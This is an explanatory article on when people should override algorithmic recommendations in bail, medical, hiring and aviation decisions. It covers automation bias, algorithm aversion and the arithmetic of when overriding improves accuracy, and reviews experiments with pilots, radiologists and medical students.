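# Human override of algorithmic recommendations in high-stakes decisions

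## What it means to override an algorithm's recommendation

In many high-stakes decisions, a computer system recommends an action and a person can choose a different one. Choosing differently is called human override. Judges setting bail see a score for the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new offence. Doctors see ranked treatments, child-protection staff see a rating for each report of abuse or neglect, and airline pilots hear instructions for avoiding a collision. The word "algorithm" covers all these systems, which range from point-based checklists to large neural networks. Most researchers who study override ask whether people reject the advice they should reject.

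In a hypothetical case, a seventy-year-old man comes into hospital with pneumonia. A decision-support system reads his record and ranks three antibiotic treatments by his chance of recovering without complications: 84% for treatment A, 79% for B and 70% for C. The doctor rejects A and prescribes B because the man has told her that years ago, in another country, he had a bad reaction to a drug closely related to A. The reaction is not in his record.

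Treatment A is the top-ranked option, the one the algorithm places first. Here it is also the recommendation, the option the algorithm proposes. The doctor's decision not to follow it is an override, as it would have been if she had chosen C or prescribed nothing. Her private information is what she knew about the patient that was not available to the algorithm. The usual argument for allowing overrides is that people may have such information.

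Many systems produce only a score, and a cut-off turns that score into a recommendation. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, describes how this works in Virginia, where pretrial officers assess people between arrest and trial. The officer assigns points for attributes such as employment and a history of drug abuse, then converts the total into a risk level. A grid combines the risk level with the type of charge to give a recommendation of "release" or "detain". People wrote these rules, and officers enter the facts. Two officers in one Virginia agency gave Riley different accounts of how many hours a week count as employment. So a recommendation already contains some human judgement before anyone decides whether to override it.

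### The four possible results

Suppose we knew which treatment was best for the man with pneumonia. The algorithm's advice is then either right or wrong, and the doctor either follows or rejects it.

| | The doctor follows the advice | The doctor rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **The advice is right** | Good decision, no override | Mistaken override: a worse option replaces a better one. Algorithm aversion makes this result more common. |
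| **The advice is wrong** | Commission error: the doctor acts on wrong advice. Automation bias makes this result more common. | Corrective override: a better option replaces a worse one. |

Automation bias and algorithm aversion are tendencies, so a single decision cannot establish either. Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. A commission error, which means acting on incorrect advice, can have other causes. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier experiments in which some people looked at all the information contradicting the advice and followed the advice anyway, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

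Algorithm aversion means giving an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) applies the term to people who choose a human forecaster over a more accurate statistical model. A doctor who rejects good advice once, for a sensible reason that turns out not to matter, is not averse to algorithms. Much of the literature instead uses the terms over-reliance (accepting incorrect advice) and under-reliance (rejecting correct advice), as defined in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026).

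The table fits a choice between two options exactly, but a choice among three only roughly. Suppose the algorithm recommends treatment A when B is best. A doctor who rejects A and prescribes C may leave the patient worse off than A would have, in which case her override was a mistake even though she was right to doubt the recommendation. Classification also depends on how "right" is defined. A recommended treatment can offer the best odds, say an 84% chance of recovery, and the patient can still die. An investigator who judges by the odds may therefore put the same override in a different cell from one who judges by the outcome.

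Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, measured how often people followed and overrode both correct and incorrect advice in a low-stakes task. They asked 240 people to each judge whether 16 used cars were overpriced, with advice from a language model. Three car experts determined the correct answers, and the researchers chose listings so that the model was right on exactly 75% of them. Participants overrode correct advice in 20.8% of all decisions and incorrect advice in 9.7%, for a total of 30.5%, so about two-thirds of the overrides were mistaken.

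The participants rejected wrong advice more often than right advice; the figures imply rates of about 39% and 28%. But because right advice was three times as common, they were correct about 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had always followed the advice. These were lay people paid a fixed fee, and they knew little about any car that was not also in the model's input, whereas the doctor in the hypothetical case had a better basis for overriding the recommendation.

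### Errors when no advice appears

An omission error is a failure to act because the automated system gave no prompt. For example, a doctor who has come to rely on the hospital's software to warn her about dangerous drug combinations makes an omission error if she misses one that the software also missed. This is not an override, and it is not in the table, because there was no advice to follow or reject.

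The distinction between omission and commission errors comes from aviation research. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, defines omission errors as failures to notice a problem because an automated aid did not detect it, and commission errors as following an automated directive without checking it against other information, or even when that information contradicts it. Automation bias can produce both, according to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010).

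People also miss problems when they work without automation, so an experiment on omission errors needs a comparison without it. Lyell and colleagues included one when they tested 120 senior medical students on a simulated prescribing system. Each scenario contained one medicine that the patient should never receive. The students missed it in 49% of scenarios when they had no warning software, and in 78% when the software was running but raised no alert about that medicine. The automation accounts for only the difference, about 29 percentage points.

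Not all studies use these terms the same way. Lyell and colleagues also counted it as an omission error when a student dismissed a correct alert from the software, because the dangerous medicine still reached the patient. In the table, this is a mistaken override because the student rejected correct advice.

Alberdi et al. (2009) argue that several different mechanisms can lead a person to miss what an alerting system missed, and that the term "over-reliance" encourages people to wrongly attribute these omission errors to laziness. Retraining staff, the favoured response, addresses only some of these mechanisms.

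### Discretion, rules and direction

The doctor's choice of treatment B was a discretionary override, meaning that it rested on the operator's own judgement. A policy override follows a standing rule for a class of cases. For example, a hospital might forbid treatment A for all patients with kidney failure, even when the algorithm ranks it first, or a probation service might put everyone convicted of a certain offence under its closest supervision, regardless of their risk scores. Staff who apply such a rule are not judging the individual case, so a bad result counts against the rule and the people who made it. If a study counts both kinds of override together, its results cannot show whether bad outcomes came from poor judgement or from a poor rule.

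People also make private rules about when to override. One officer in Riley's study never recommended bond for people charged with child sex offences because of how it would look. No agency policy required this, so his overrides were discretionary, even though he had made the decision before meeting any of the defendants.

An override can also move a recommendation towards more caution, as when a pretrial officer changes "release" to "detain", or towards less, as when the officer changes "detain" to "release". Officers with the same worry can choose either direction. One officer told Riley that she would not recommend release for a homeless daily heroin user because she expected such a person to end up back in jail or dead; a colleague elsewhere might recommend release with drug counselling. For rape charges, another officer preferred to say "no bond" and let the judge overrule him, so that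 a later crime could not "come back on pretrial". Such caution protects the public and the officer but keeps the defendant in jail.

The direction of an override matters to anyone assessing it because the two possible mistakes differ in how much harm they do and how visible they are. Everybody can see the mistake when a released defendant commits a crime, but a jailed defendant who would have committed no crime if released looks like any other prisoner.

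### Why an override rate does not measure quality

The override rate is the easiest thing to measure. Agencies track it, and some regulate it. Under Virginia's guidelines, for example, pretrial officers should override no more than 15% of recommendations. The rate alone doesn't show whether the overrides were good decisions.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues, 2022) uses simple arithmetic to show that the same override rate can produce very different accuracy. An algorithm might be right on eight of twelve loan applications, while a person follows it on eight and rejects it on four, an override rate of one in three. If the four rejections fall on the four bad recommendations, all twelve decisions are right, but if they fall on good recommendations, only four decisions are right and accuracy drops from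 100% to 33.3%.

For any choice between two options, the general relation is

final accuracy = algorithm's accuracy + share of corrective overrides − share of mistaken overrides.

In the used-car experiment that gives 75 + 9.7 − 20.8, or about 64%. The override rate is the sum of the two shares, while accuracy depends on the difference between them, and a sum does not determine a difference. (How often an override must be right before overriding pays is a separate calculation, the break-even formula.)

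A change in the override rate is also hard to interpret. Mishra and colleagues varied how much the display revealed about the model's assessment. Between the barest display and the fullest, overrides fell from 35% to 26% of decisions and accuracy rose from 61.8% to 66.9%. Participants had mostly become more willing to agree with the model rather than better at judging its advice, and agreeing more often raises accuracy when the model is right three times in four. They rejected 35% of the wrong advice with the fullest display, compared with 44% with the barest, although that drop could be due to chance. If the model had been wrong three times in four, the same shift in behaviour would have lowered accuracy from about 50% to 46%.

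Outside the laboratory, a given override rate can have even more causes. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in clinical diagnosis, notes that a rate near zero may reflect uncritical acceptance, but could equally reflect an accurate model, easy cases, well-chosen alert thresholds or a workflow that leaves no room to disagree. A high rate may reflect alert fatigue, in which staff habitually dismiss warnings because they receive so many, rather than vigilance. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) observes that researchers have not agreed on a correct rate of acceptance, so they tend to define good reliance by whether the advice was correct.

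Recorded rates can also undercount overrides. Some of Riley's officers got around the 15% ceiling by writing notes to the court about aggravating or mitigating circumstances, which are not recorded as overrides. One admitted that when a defendant was close to the cutoff, he would "play with" the answers on employment and drug history to see whether the recommendation changed. If he kept the new answer, the file recorded him as agreeing with the instrument.

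Agreement also does not prove that the advice had any influence. A doctor who had settled on treatment A before she saw the ranking did not follow the algorithm in any meaningful sense. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore records a person's first decision before the advice appears, then examines the cases in which the two conflict. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) splits the loss from poor reliance into the loss from misjudging which recommendations to reject and the loss from rejecting too many or too few. If a doctor rejects 20 of 100 recommendations, the first loss is the gap between her results and those of an ideal decision-maker who must also reject exactly 20 but chooses the best 20 to reject. The second is how much better the ideal decision-maker would do if free to reject a different number. A hospital cannot calculate either loss from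 the override rate alone.

### The option nobody tried

The discussion so far has assumed an observer who knows the right answer, but there is no such observer for the man with pneumonia. He received treatment B, so what would have happened on treatment A is a counterfactual. Jakubik and colleagues call this a major challenge for decision-making in general, since in real use people can see only the outcome of the chosen option. Their own loan experiment had the same problem, so they had to score participants against estimated outcomes.

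The hospital cannot tell from this one patient's outcome whether the override made a difference. Before treatment there are four possibilities: he would recover on either drug, on neither, only on A, or only on B. If he recovers on B, either the override saved him or he would have recovered on A too. If he dies on B, either the override killed him or neither drug would have saved him. The doctor will probably remember a recovery as vindication, but the record does not support that conclusion. Giving him A afterwards would not settle the question, because he would already have been treated and his condition would have changed.

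Comparing recovery rates across many patients does not by itself show whether overrides help, because doctors choose which recommendations to reject, often for reasons that also affect recovery. Suppose 70% of patients recover when the doctors on a ward override the system and 90% recover when they follow it. The doctors may override mainly for the frailest patients. If only 60% of the patients in the override group would have recovered on the top-ranked treatment, overriding raised that group's recovery rate by ten percentage points. If far more than 70% would have recovered on it, overriding did serious harm.

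Researchers cannot observe what would have happened under the option an operator rejected, and they deal with this in different ways. Theorists assume the relevant probabilities and calculate the consequences. Experimenters fix the right answer in advance. Skitka, for example, told participants that their gauges were always accurate, then had the automated aid contradict the gauges. Bail researchers compare lenient and strict judges who see similar defendants, using people released by one judge to stand in for people jailed by another. This partly corrects for selective labels, the problem that outcomes exist only for those released. In field trials, researchers switch the algorithm on for some cases or decision-makers and off for others, at random where possible, and compare the groups. In follow-up studies, they look for outcomes that appear whichever option the operator took, such as a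 new offence by someone whose risk level an officer had raised. Accident investigators have a single case, and use recordings, wreckage and simulation to reconstruct what the rejected option would probably have done.

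## When rejecting the top-ranked option should help

Four probabilities determine whether overrides raise or lower accuracy, defined here as the share of decisions that pick the best option. Let p be the probability that the top-ranked option is best. When it is not, the operator rejects it with probability h, and the replacement is then the best option with probability r. When the top-ranked option is best, the operator rejects it with probability f. Without overrides, accuracy would be p.

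An override adds a best decision only if the top-ranked option is not best (1 − p), the operator rejects it (h) and the operator then finds the best of the others (r). It removes a best decision if the top-ranked option is best (p) and the operator rejects it anyway (f). Therefore

change in the share of best decisions = (1 − p)hr − pf.

Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 pneumonia patients, and the algorithm's top-ranked treatment is best for 900 of them (p = 0.90). The doctors reject half of the 100 bad recommendations (h = 0.50) and always choose the best replacement (r = 1), so 50 more patients get the best treatment. But they also reject one in ten of the good recommendations (f = 0.10), so 90 patients who would have received the best treatment no longer do. The share of patients who get it falls from 90% to 86%, even though the doctors are five times as likely to reject a bad recommendation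 as a good one.

If the doctors reject only one in twenty good recommendations (f = 0.05), they lose 45 best decisions instead of 90, and accuracy rises by half a point to 90.5%. But if, after rightly rejecting the first of three treatments, they pick the better of the other two only half the time (r = 0.5), they gain just 25 best decisions and still lose 45. Accuracy then falls to 88%, two points below the original 90%. These doctors are quite good at noticing a bad recommendation, but they do harm because they often don't know what to prescribe instead.

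With only two options, r is always 1, because whoever rejects the worse option must take the better one. If both kinds of error are also equally bad, overrides help only if more than half of them are right. In the first example, 50 of 140 overrides (36%) were right; in the second, 50 of 95 (53%) were.

That test gets harder to pass as the algorithm improves. For two options, the formula gives a gain only if h/f is greater than p/(1 − p), which grows quickly as p nears 1:

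| Algorithm's accuracy (p) | How many times likelier the operator must be to reject bad advice than good | Largest f that avoids a loss when h = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 3 | 16.7% |
| 90% | 9 | 5.6% |
| 95% | 19 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 99 | 0.5% |

In the used-car experiment, people needed a ratio of 3 but reached only about 1.4. If an algorithm is right 99% of the time, an operator who rejects just 1% of its good recommendations would have to reject 99% of its bad ones to break even.

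These figures are averages, and p can vary widely between kinds of cases. An algorithm might be right for 99% of ordinary pneumonia patients and 60% of those with a rare complication. The required ratio is 99 in the first group and only 1.5 in the second, so doctors who override the algorithm only for patients with the rare complication are much more likely to help.

An operator's h and f can also change with continued use of an algorithm. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, consider three ways this could happen. Growing automation bias would lower both h and f, alert fatigue would raise both, and learning when to trust the algorithm would raise h and lower f. Of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance in their review, only 51 dealt with such changes, so the others may have measured a temporary stage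 of use.

### When one error costs more than the other

The "more than half" rule assumes that a mistaken override does as much harm as a corrective override prevents. In bail decisions few people would accept that. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, consider a choice between a safe option, such as jailing a defendant, and a risky one, such as releasing him. Call the cost of jailing someone who would have caused no trouble c_I, and the cost of releasing someone who offends or misses court c_II. If q is the chance that he would offend or miss court, release has an expected cost of q × c_II and jail an expected cost of (1 − q) × c_I. The two are equal when

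q = c_I / (c_I + c_II).

Above that threshold, jail has the lower expected cost.

Suppose a court considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a needless detention. The threshold for detention is then 20%. A judge who changes "release" to "detain" does more good than harm if more than 20% of the people she jails this way would have offended or missed court, so nearly four in five of these overrides can be needless. A judge who changes "detain" to "release" must be right more than 80% of the time. An evaluator who counts all errors equally would condemn the first judge and might praise the second for overrides that the court would consider harmful.

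The four-to-one ratio cannot be derived from the data. A court that thought the two errors equally bad would set the threshold at 50%, and one that thought needless detention worse would set it higher. Two people who agree about a defendant's risk can therefore disagree about whether to override the recommendation.

### Four reasons to override

The doctor who knew about her patient's old drug reaction had private information. A second doctor might know nothing extra but weigh the errors differently, perhaps because he considers a rare, severe side effect worse than the designers did. A third might object to the algorithm's target, because it ranks treatments by the chance of recovery without complications, while her patient, a pianist, cares most about avoiding nerve damage in his hands. A fourth might misjudge the case, rejecting treatment A because his last patient did badly on it, although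 the two cases have nothing relevant in common.

Neither an override rate nor a simple count of errors distinguishes these doctors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) separate judges who weigh errors differently from those who differ in predictive skill by comparing each bail judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. For a judge who releases 80% of defendants, they estimate how much misconduct would follow if the algorithm released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only because she wants more people released will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm. One who disagrees about which defendants are dangerous will have a lower rate if she predicts better than the algorithm and a higher rate if she predicts worse. In the city they studied, about 10% of judges did better than the algorithm.

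The comparison works for bail partly because the law defines the goal. Judges may consider a defendant's characteristics only as far as they bear on the risk that the defendant will miss court or reoffend. The pianist's doctor has no such rule, and an evaluator who scored the doctor by recovery without complications would be using the wrong measure.

People who override an algorithm may not know why they disagree with it. A doctor who misjudges a case usually believes she has noticed something the algorithm missed. In *Risk Assessment Overrides*, Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) describe the official case for overrides in US federal probation, which is that scores cannot always capture a person's unique characteristics. They found that, in practice, overrides made the predictions worse.

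### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the best-known example of useful private information in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*. A statistical table shows that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should predict that he will stay at home, despite the table.

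Meehl accepted that clinicians might be good at spotting such exceptions, but he insisted on counting how often their exceptions turned out to be right. Suppose the professor stays at home on ten of 100 Fridays, two of them because of his broken leg. An observer who departs from the table only on those two Fridays is right 92 times, compared with 90 for the table. Now suppose she also predicts a night at home on ten rainy Fridays, and the professor goes out on nine of them, his usual rate. She gains one correct prediction and loses nine, which leaves her with 84, six fewer than the table.

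Some of Meehl's contemporaries objected to applying group frequencies to individuals. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80% chance of doing so, because the causes in his own life determine what he will do. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill answered the parallel objection in medicine, that every patient is unique, by pointing out that a doctor's experience with earlier patients would then be no guide either. His reply works well against a doctor who relies on experience alone, but less well when the doctor has learned a specific fact about the patient that would change anyone's estimate, as in Meehl's example.

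The evidence on statistical prediction was already fairly strong by 1954. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, giving one point for each favourable factor. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime after release, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. The psychiatrists' predictions of success on parole were correct in about 85% and 80% of cases, and those of Burgess's method in about 86%. Their predictions of failure were correct in about 30% and 51% of cases, and those of his method in about 51%. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess's method gave a forecast for every man.

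Recht summarises two later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. The first, by Grove and colleagues in 2000, covered 136 comparisons between clinical judgement and mechanical rules. The rules were more accurate by at least about five percentage points in 46% of the comparisons, the two were roughly level in 48%, and clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. The second, from 2006, covered 48 predictions. Statistical methods did better in 52% of them, the two performed similarly in 38%, and clinicians did better in 10%.

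Recht argues that statistical rules were almost certain to outperform people in Meehl's comparison, because both had the same data, a short list of possible outcomes and a score based on averages. Imagine 100 defendants with identical records, of whom 70 will return to court. A rule that predicts "will return" for everyone is right 70 times. A person who has no other information and tries to pick out the 30 who will not return can expect to be right only 58 times. As long as the future resembles the past, nobody using only the rule's data can beat the best statistical rule on average.

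This is a strong argument against overriding based on facts already included in the algorithm's calculation. It applies much less to the doctor who knows about the drug reaction, because she has data the algorithm lacks. The meta-analyses also compared people with formulas, whereas an operator who can override sees the formula's answer first and can usually accept it. Someone who is less accurate than the algorithm when working alone could still improve on its results by intervening rarely.

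An experiment with built-in broken legs shows that ordinary people can do this under favourable conditions. In *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) asked 1,083 people online to decide whether to hire each of 25 fictional applicants. An applicant's quality depended on the role, which only the participant knew, and a personality type, which only the algorithm knew. Every engineering applicant was good, compared with 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. Making the best use of either the role or the personality type alone would give 76% correct decisions.

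Participants without advice were right 69.5% of the time. One group got advice from an algorithm designed to be as accurate as possible by itself. They overrode 19.7% of its recommendations and were right 76.2% of the time, about the same as if they had always followed it. Roughly half of their overrides were therefore correct, which is the break-even point for a choice between two options. Another group's algorithm ignored engineers and was designed only to sort the sales and communications applicants. This group overrode 25.6% of recommendations and was right more often, 81.6% of the time. They tended to reject "don't hire" for engineers, where they knew the answer, and the advice was more useful on the applicants they were unsure about.

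This is complementarity, in which a person and an algorithm together do better than either alone. It is uncommon, and McLaughlin and Spiess cite a review by Hemmer and colleagues in which the assisted person performed best in only 16 of 53 articles. The participants in McLaughlin and Spiess's own study saw a chart of the whole applicant pool and a reminder that the algorithm did not know the role. Doctors seldom know so exactly what their software leaves out.

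### Risk and benefit

An operator can also have good reason to override a recommendation even when every prediction is accurate. Many algorithms rank people by risk, and staff then give the highest-ranked people priority for help. But the people at greatest risk are not always the ones who would benefit most from that help.

Suppose a hospital has one intensive-care bed and two patients. The first has a 60% chance of dying without the bed and a 58% chance with it. The second has a 20% chance without it and an 8% chance with it. A ranking by risk of death puts the first patient on top, but the bed would lower that patient's risk by only 2 percentage points, compared with 12 for the second. A doctor who gives the bed to the second patient is right to override the ranking. She may still look reckless afterwards, because the first patient will probably die.

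Whether to intervene depends on the treatment effect, the difference between what would happen to a person with the intervention and without it. McLaughlin and Spiess define the best decision as intervening when the expected effect, given everything known about the case, is positive. They also describe when a prediction is enough. Hiring someone does not change how able that person already is, so a manager who can predict ability only has to compare it with the cost of hiring. Bail is similar in one narrow respect, because jail prevents nearly all missed court dates while it lasts and so prevents more of them among people who are more likely to miss court. Medicine and child protection are different, since a treatment or a home visit may do little for the worst cases and a lot for moderate ones.

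Even for bail, a risk score leaves out alternative interventions. Recht quotes critics who argue that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help find better interventions. A judge cannot tell from a high score for missing court whether a reminder or bus fare would get the defendant to appear.

Benefit can differ from risk, but people who override a recommendation may still judge the benefit badly. Angelova and colleagues cite a study by Abaluck and colleagues of doctors treating atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Most departures from the treatment guidelines could not be justified by measurable differences in treatment effects between patients, though doctors may respond to something the records omit. Many doctors' decisions were no better than random. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives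 follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more, in which case some departures reflect expertise.

### Scoring an override with the model's own numbers

A hospital could be misled if it used the algorithm's scores to measure the harm from overrides. By those scores, giving the man with pneumonia treatment B (79%) instead of A (84%) appears to be a loss of five percentage points, and adding up such differences over a year would give the total loss from overrides.

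This method can never find a useful override, because the top-ranked option has the highest score by definition and any departure from it counts as a loss or a tie. The method uses the algorithm's scores as if they were correct, even for the patients where the doctor thought they were wrong. If the man's earlier reaction means that his real chance on A was 50%, her override gained him 29 percentage points.

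An algorithm's scores can be accurate on average but wrong for the patients whose treatment doctors change. Suppose 100 patients each have a score of 84% for treatment A, and 84 of them would recover on it. Doctors choose treatment B for ten of these patients because of facts missing from the record. Only five of the ten would have recovered on A, compared with 79 of the other 90, so the score was far too high for the ten. If eight of them recover on B, three more patients recover because of the overrides, but an evaluation based on the scores would show a loss because B scored lower than A.

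It is equally unjustified to assume that the doctors must have known something. McLaughlin and Spiess split the value of a recommendation system into the result if everyone followed the advice and the gain or loss from people departing from it. They could calculate both in their hiring experiment because they had decided in advance which applicants were good. They note that calculating the first part from only the outcomes of people's actual decisions requires further assumptions. Angelova and colleagues have the same difficulty with defendants whom a judge jailed and the algorithm would have released, so they rely on comparisons between judges.

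### When a recommendation changes what people want

Besides giving the operator information to weigh, a recommendation may change how much she fears each kind of mistake. In their 2022 model, McLaughlin and Spiess add a personal penalty that the decision-maker bears only when she rejects the advice and turns out to be wrong. For instance, a judge who releases a defendant against a "detain" recommendation may face more criticism if the defendant offends than she would have faced without any recommendation.

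Write D for this extra cost. The judge now releases against the advice only if the chance of a bad outcome is at most

c_I / (c_I + c_II + D).

If the two ordinary errors are equally bad, a judge without this fear releases a defendant whenever his risk is 50% or less. If D is twice as bad as an ordinary error, the fearful judge's threshold drops to 25%. Suppose she considers the recommendation and everything else she knows, and puts the defendant's risk at 35%. By the court's weighing of the errors she should release him, but she jails him because the recommendation has made a mistaken release worse for her.

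McLaughlin and Spiess give an artificial example in which the judge sees one random number between 0 and 1, the algorithm receives another, and the defendant will offend if the two add up to at least 1. The algorithm recommends detention when its number is above one half. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the judge and the algorithm would each be wrong 25% of the time on their own. A judge who uses the recommendation purely as information is wrong 12.5% of the time. Her error rate rises to about 14% if she faces an added penalty, D, of twice the ordinary penalty for an error when she rejects a "detain" recommendation and the defendant offends. She then releases fewer people who offend, but the rise in needless detentions is larger. If she never rejects "detain", her error rate is nearly 19%.

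Advice still helps in this example, even with the most fearful judge. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in other settings it can make the judge's decisions worse than they would be without it. That could not happen to a decision-maker who interpreted the advice correctly and had no extra fear of rejecting it.

McLaughlin and Spiess offer two explanations for the extra loss, D. The first is institutional pressure, since an audit, a lawsuit or a public outcry is more likely when a bad result follows a rejected recommendation. This pressure falls mainly on people who reject cautious advice, because a doctor who orders an unnecessary test rarely gets sued. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses more strongly than equal gains. If a judge treats the recommended action as her starting point and weighs losses twice as much as gains, D equals the ordinary loss from the error and her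 threshold falls from 50% to 33%. As evidence that something like this happens in court, they cite Albright (2023), who found that recommendations changed how bail judges weighed risks.

In the model, the judge and the algorithm's designer initially agree on how bad each error is. If the judge is more lenient than the designer wants, the added fear may bring her decisions closer to the designer's goal, though it still makes her use less of what she knows. When they agree, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest issuing the intimidating recommendation less often and giving none when the algorithm is unsure. They show that some policy of this kind does at least as well as the judge alone or the algorithm alone, whichever is better, provided that withholding a recommendation carries no penalty itself.

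## Experiments in which the algorithm's advice was wrong

Whether overrides help depends partly on h, the probability that an operator rejects a bad recommendation. Experimenters measure h by deliberately mixing wrong advice with correct advice, recording which is which, and counting how often people follow each kind.

### Students and pilots in flight simulators

Research on automation bias began in aviation. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that compared cockpit tasks done with and without a computer's help. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes it as the first direct comparison of this kind. Skitka's report to NASA gives the full design of an experiment with the same number of students and the same error rates as the 1999 experiment.

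Eighty undergraduates each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They had to follow a moving target with a joystick, which took most of their attention, and press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marked point on a map. The researchers scored 100 of these events. Half the students had only the gauges and the map. The other half also had an automated monitor that announced events and displayed instructions. It failed to announce six events, and six times it displayed an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The experimenters told these students that the monitor could fail in both ways and that their other instruments were always right.

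The students followed 65% of the false instructions, an average of 3.92 out of six. Nearly a quarter followed all six, and one followed none. They also missed 41% of the events that the monitor failed to announce, while students without a monitor missed 3% of the same events.

On average the students guessed that about 82% of the monitor's instructions were correct, when the true figure was 94%, so excessive faith in it does not explain these results. They had reason to check, and checking took only a glance, but the joystick task competed for their attention. The 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* attributes complacency about automation to this kind of competition. Students who agreed most strongly that the monitor let them off-load responsibility also followed more of the false instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they filled in the questionnaire afterwards,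 so some may just have been describing how they had behaved.

Even so, the monitor helped overall. Students who had it got 88.7 of the 100 events right on average, compared with 83.7 for those without it. They got about eleven more right among the 88 events on which it worked properly, but about two fewer because of missing announcements and about four fewer because of false instructions. Results from the planted errors alone would therefore wrongly suggest that students did better without the monitor overall.

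Professional pilots also followed false advice. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the cockpit's alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The researchers had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Nearly all of the pilots shut down an engine. In a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

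Operators who follow wrong advice may believe that they checked it. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerised aircraft and found that they were likely to "remember" warning signs that they would have expected but that had not been there. Asking operators whether they verified the advice is therefore a poor way to find out. Trying to make some pilots feel more accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, regardless of this attempt, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. However, this comparison was post hoc, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

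### Radiologists with false suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-documented medical experiment. In it, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each mammogram came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed an AI system had produced. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the remaining 40.

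| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 59.9 points |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 56.5 points |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 36.8 points |

The three groups performed almost equally well when the software's suggestion was right, and experience made a large difference only when it was wrong. A hospital would therefore see hardly any difference between its junior and senior radiologists if it compared them on cases the software had classified correctly.

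Experience seems to have made radiologists better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, which the ratio h/f measures. The most experienced group did better on wrong suggestions and also rejected slightly fewer of the right ones, about 18% compared with 20% for the inexperienced group. If they had simply been more sceptical of all suggestions, they would have rejected more of the right ones.

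That ability was just enough to make the very experienced radiologists' overrides worthwhile in this experiment. Someone who accepted every suggestion on the last 40 images would have been right 70% of the time. At the rates in the table, the very experienced radiologists would be right on about 71% of those images, the moderately experienced on 64% and the inexperienced on 62%. The two less experienced groups lost more accuracy by overriding correct suggestions than they gained by overriding wrong ones.

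The direction of the error also mattered. When the algorithm suggested a higher category than the correct one, it influenced the inexperienced radiologists most. Their average score on the researchers' measure of bias was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. In a clinic, this kind of mistake could send a healthy woman for further tests.

Sánchez considers the experiment strong evidence that radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but a poor guide to the size of the effect in routine screening. The experiment used no real AI system, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers.

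The table also lacks a baseline, because the radiologists had a suggestion for every image. The inexperienced group's accuracy was about 60 points lower with wrong suggestions than with right ones, but without a baseline we can't tell how much the right ones helped and how much the wrong ones harmed. If the group would have been right 60% of the time without suggestions, right suggestions raised their accuracy by about 20 points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. If they would have been right only 40% of the time, those two figures are swapped.

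*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulated diagnostic task in which wrong AI advice reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below its level without AI. The review says that correct advice raised the probability of a correct decision tenfold, but this figure probably refers to the odds, since a probability that starts above 10% cannot increase tenfold. The review also cites evidence that junior trainees and non-specialists agree with wrong AI output more often than other clinicians do.

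Even the most experienced group of radiologists misclassified more than half of the images that came with a wrong suggestion. The 2010 review found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice could not overcome it.

### Cancers that the software did not mark

Software can also mislead a radiologist by failing to mark a cancer. Sánchez describes an experiment in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers caught a median of 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they had the AI.

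These are omission errors, and the baseline here is each reader's unaided performance. The results were similar in the flight experiment and in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment with medical students.

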